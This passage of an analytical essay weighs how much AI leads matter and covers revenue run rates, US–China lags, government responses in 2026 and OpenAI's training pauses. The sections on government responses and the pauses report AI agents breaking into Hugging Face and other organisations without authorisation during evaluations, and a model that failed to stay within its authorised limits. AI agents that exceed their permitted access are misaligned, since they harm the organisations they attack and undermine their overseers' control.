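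A model's owner needs chips to run it as well as to train it. Suppose two countries have equally good systems, but one can run a million copies and the other 100,000. If 1,000 copies take a day to find one serious software flaw, the first country finds 1,000 flaws a day and the second finds 100, even though testing one copy of each system would show no difference.

A short lag can also depend on learning from the leader, so it doesn't measure how fast the follower could advance alone. If Chinese companies learn from American papers and train on the outputs of American models, they may stay six months behind however fast the Americans go, yet take much longer to make the next advance on their own.

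Military use also requires things the tests don't measure, such as secret data, secure networks and officers who trust the system. China's armed forces could download an open model on the day of its release and still take years to build it into their planning. They could also use an older model well while a rival struggled to introduce a better one.

An open model is sometimes more useful than a stronger closed one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Hugging Face asked leading closed models to help it respond. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used an open Chinese model from Zhipu AI, according to @IT's Japanese report *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

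### Where the money went

Most published revenue figures for AI companies are "run rates", which usually multiply a recent month's revenue by 12. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published audited accounts to support the figures below.

| Company | Date | Reported annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion |
| OpenAI | Mid-August 2026 | Over $40 billion |
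| OpenAI | Late September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Over $65 billion |

The Anthropic figure is from Cloutier and colleagues, whose firm sells estimates of AI companies' finances. The last OpenAI figure comes from unnamed sources cited in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026). Compared with the earlier 2026 figure, it implies growth of about 70 per cent in under seven weeks. Astra came out during those weeks and may have helped, but the two figures come from different reports and may not measure the same things.

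Even if these numbers are somewhat too high, two companies are earning a great deal of revenue. Both have kept growing while the lead changed every few weeks. A company apparently doesn't need a long lead to earn a lot if it stays close to the leader.

Epoch AI points out that models small enough for a home computer trail the best ones by a year or less, so a company would struggle to keep a market advantage without improving its models. The economist Brad DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that the winner no longer takes all if the best model's edge over the rest has really shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent. But those percentages mean little because the ECI has no natural zero. In spring 2026 the best closed model scored 159.4 and the best open one 151.6, a difference of 5 per cent. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the ranking unchanged but raise the difference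 to 15 per cent.

Usage data differ from revenue data. OpenRouter is a service that lets customers switch between many companies' models. According to @IT, Chinese models' share of the text that businesses processed through it rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. Price-conscious companies are probably more likely to use such a service, while many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

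Chinese models are also cheaper. If they cost a tenth as much as American ones, their 63 per cent of the text would account for only about 15 per cent of the spending. Some of that money would go to American firms, since anyone with enough chips can run an open model and charge for it.

DeepSeek's milestone did not move the industry's revenue to China. The success of open models may have lowered prices, which would benefit AI users everywhere and leave the leading companies with less money for chips.

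### What governments did, and why

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face without authorisation. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to METR, which investigated it. The target was a real company, whereas Mythos Preview's results came from tests.

The breach may not have caused all the government action that followed it. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by Baker Botts, another American law firm, says that federal agencies increased their enforcement after a wave of such breaches, and gives a Federal Trade Commission investigation as an example. But Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If Axios is right, the disclosure did not start the investigation, though the breach may have made it tougher or more prominent.

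On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four things:

- internal controls on their models
- a team to check those controls
- an outside auditor
- a board committee to review the results

The accord has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding".

Parts of the accord look like a response to the breach. It includes a request that companies prevent their models from hacking or gaining access to computers in unintended ways. That concern is about AI acting on its own, whereas the June order was more about what people might do with capable models. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats, which had concerned officials for years.

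CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to have the internal team and outside auditor in place by the end of 2026, and minimum standards by the end of January 2027. The officials also said that AI companies' new discoveries about cryptography, the codes that protect data, posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

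In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims include sharing methods for testing models and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. That channel makes more sense as a response to accidents than to either country's lead in AI.

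Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement, on human control of nuclear weapons, in November 2024, before any of the three milestones, so some agreement of this kind was evidently possible without the milestones.

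The milestones had even less influence on the laws that took shape in 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, but the state legislature passed it in June 2025. The European Union postponed rules on high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement took effect two weeks after the breach, but the European Commission had proposed it the previous November. Legislation takes so long that a new law usually addresses concerns lawmakers had a year or more earlier.

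One response clearly followed a new capability. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and hinted that it might ban American firms from using those companies' models. @IT reports that by the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models.

The responses that the breach did influence might also have followed from another incident. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, and OpenAI reported further trouble with its agents in September. Anthropic might have been slower to disclose its own breaches without OpenAI's example. But AI capabilities were growing, and by the summer of 2026 companies were testing enough capable agents that some serious breach was likely, though its timing was partly chance.

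### OpenAI's pauses

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. In late September it paused training again after further incidents. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

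Counterfactual arguments need small changes, such as a delay to one developer, so these pauses seem to offer a way to see how much a few weeks matter. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. OpenAI still launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claimed to be ahead of Anthropic on several tests. Its reported revenue had also kept rising. The pauses evidently did not push OpenAI out of the leading group.

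Scores on Epoch's index can't show that the delay had no effect. Customers who would have got GPT-6.1 Astra in October waited between 17 and 47 days longer for its successor. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about half a point in two weeks and 1.8 points in 47 days. Epoch's margin of error for a single model is several points, so even a pause that set OpenAI back by its full length would be too small to detect on the index.

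There is also no good comparison group, because Anthropic paused some of its own riskier training that summer and Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. If every leading company slowed down a little, OpenAI could keep its place, but that wouldn't show what would have happened if it had paused alone. OpenAI also continued some of its work during the August pause and may have used the time to fix problems that would have delayed it later.

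The pauses are better evidence of whether a company can stop briefly without losing much of its lead. If a company leads Chinese models by four to nine months, a two-week pause would use up 5 to 12 per cent of that lead, assuming that the Chinese companies lost no time. If those companies depend on distilling American models, a pause would slow them too, and the lead would shrink by less.

A longer pause is harder to judge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be for them to feel comfortable slowing down, nobody had a clear answer.
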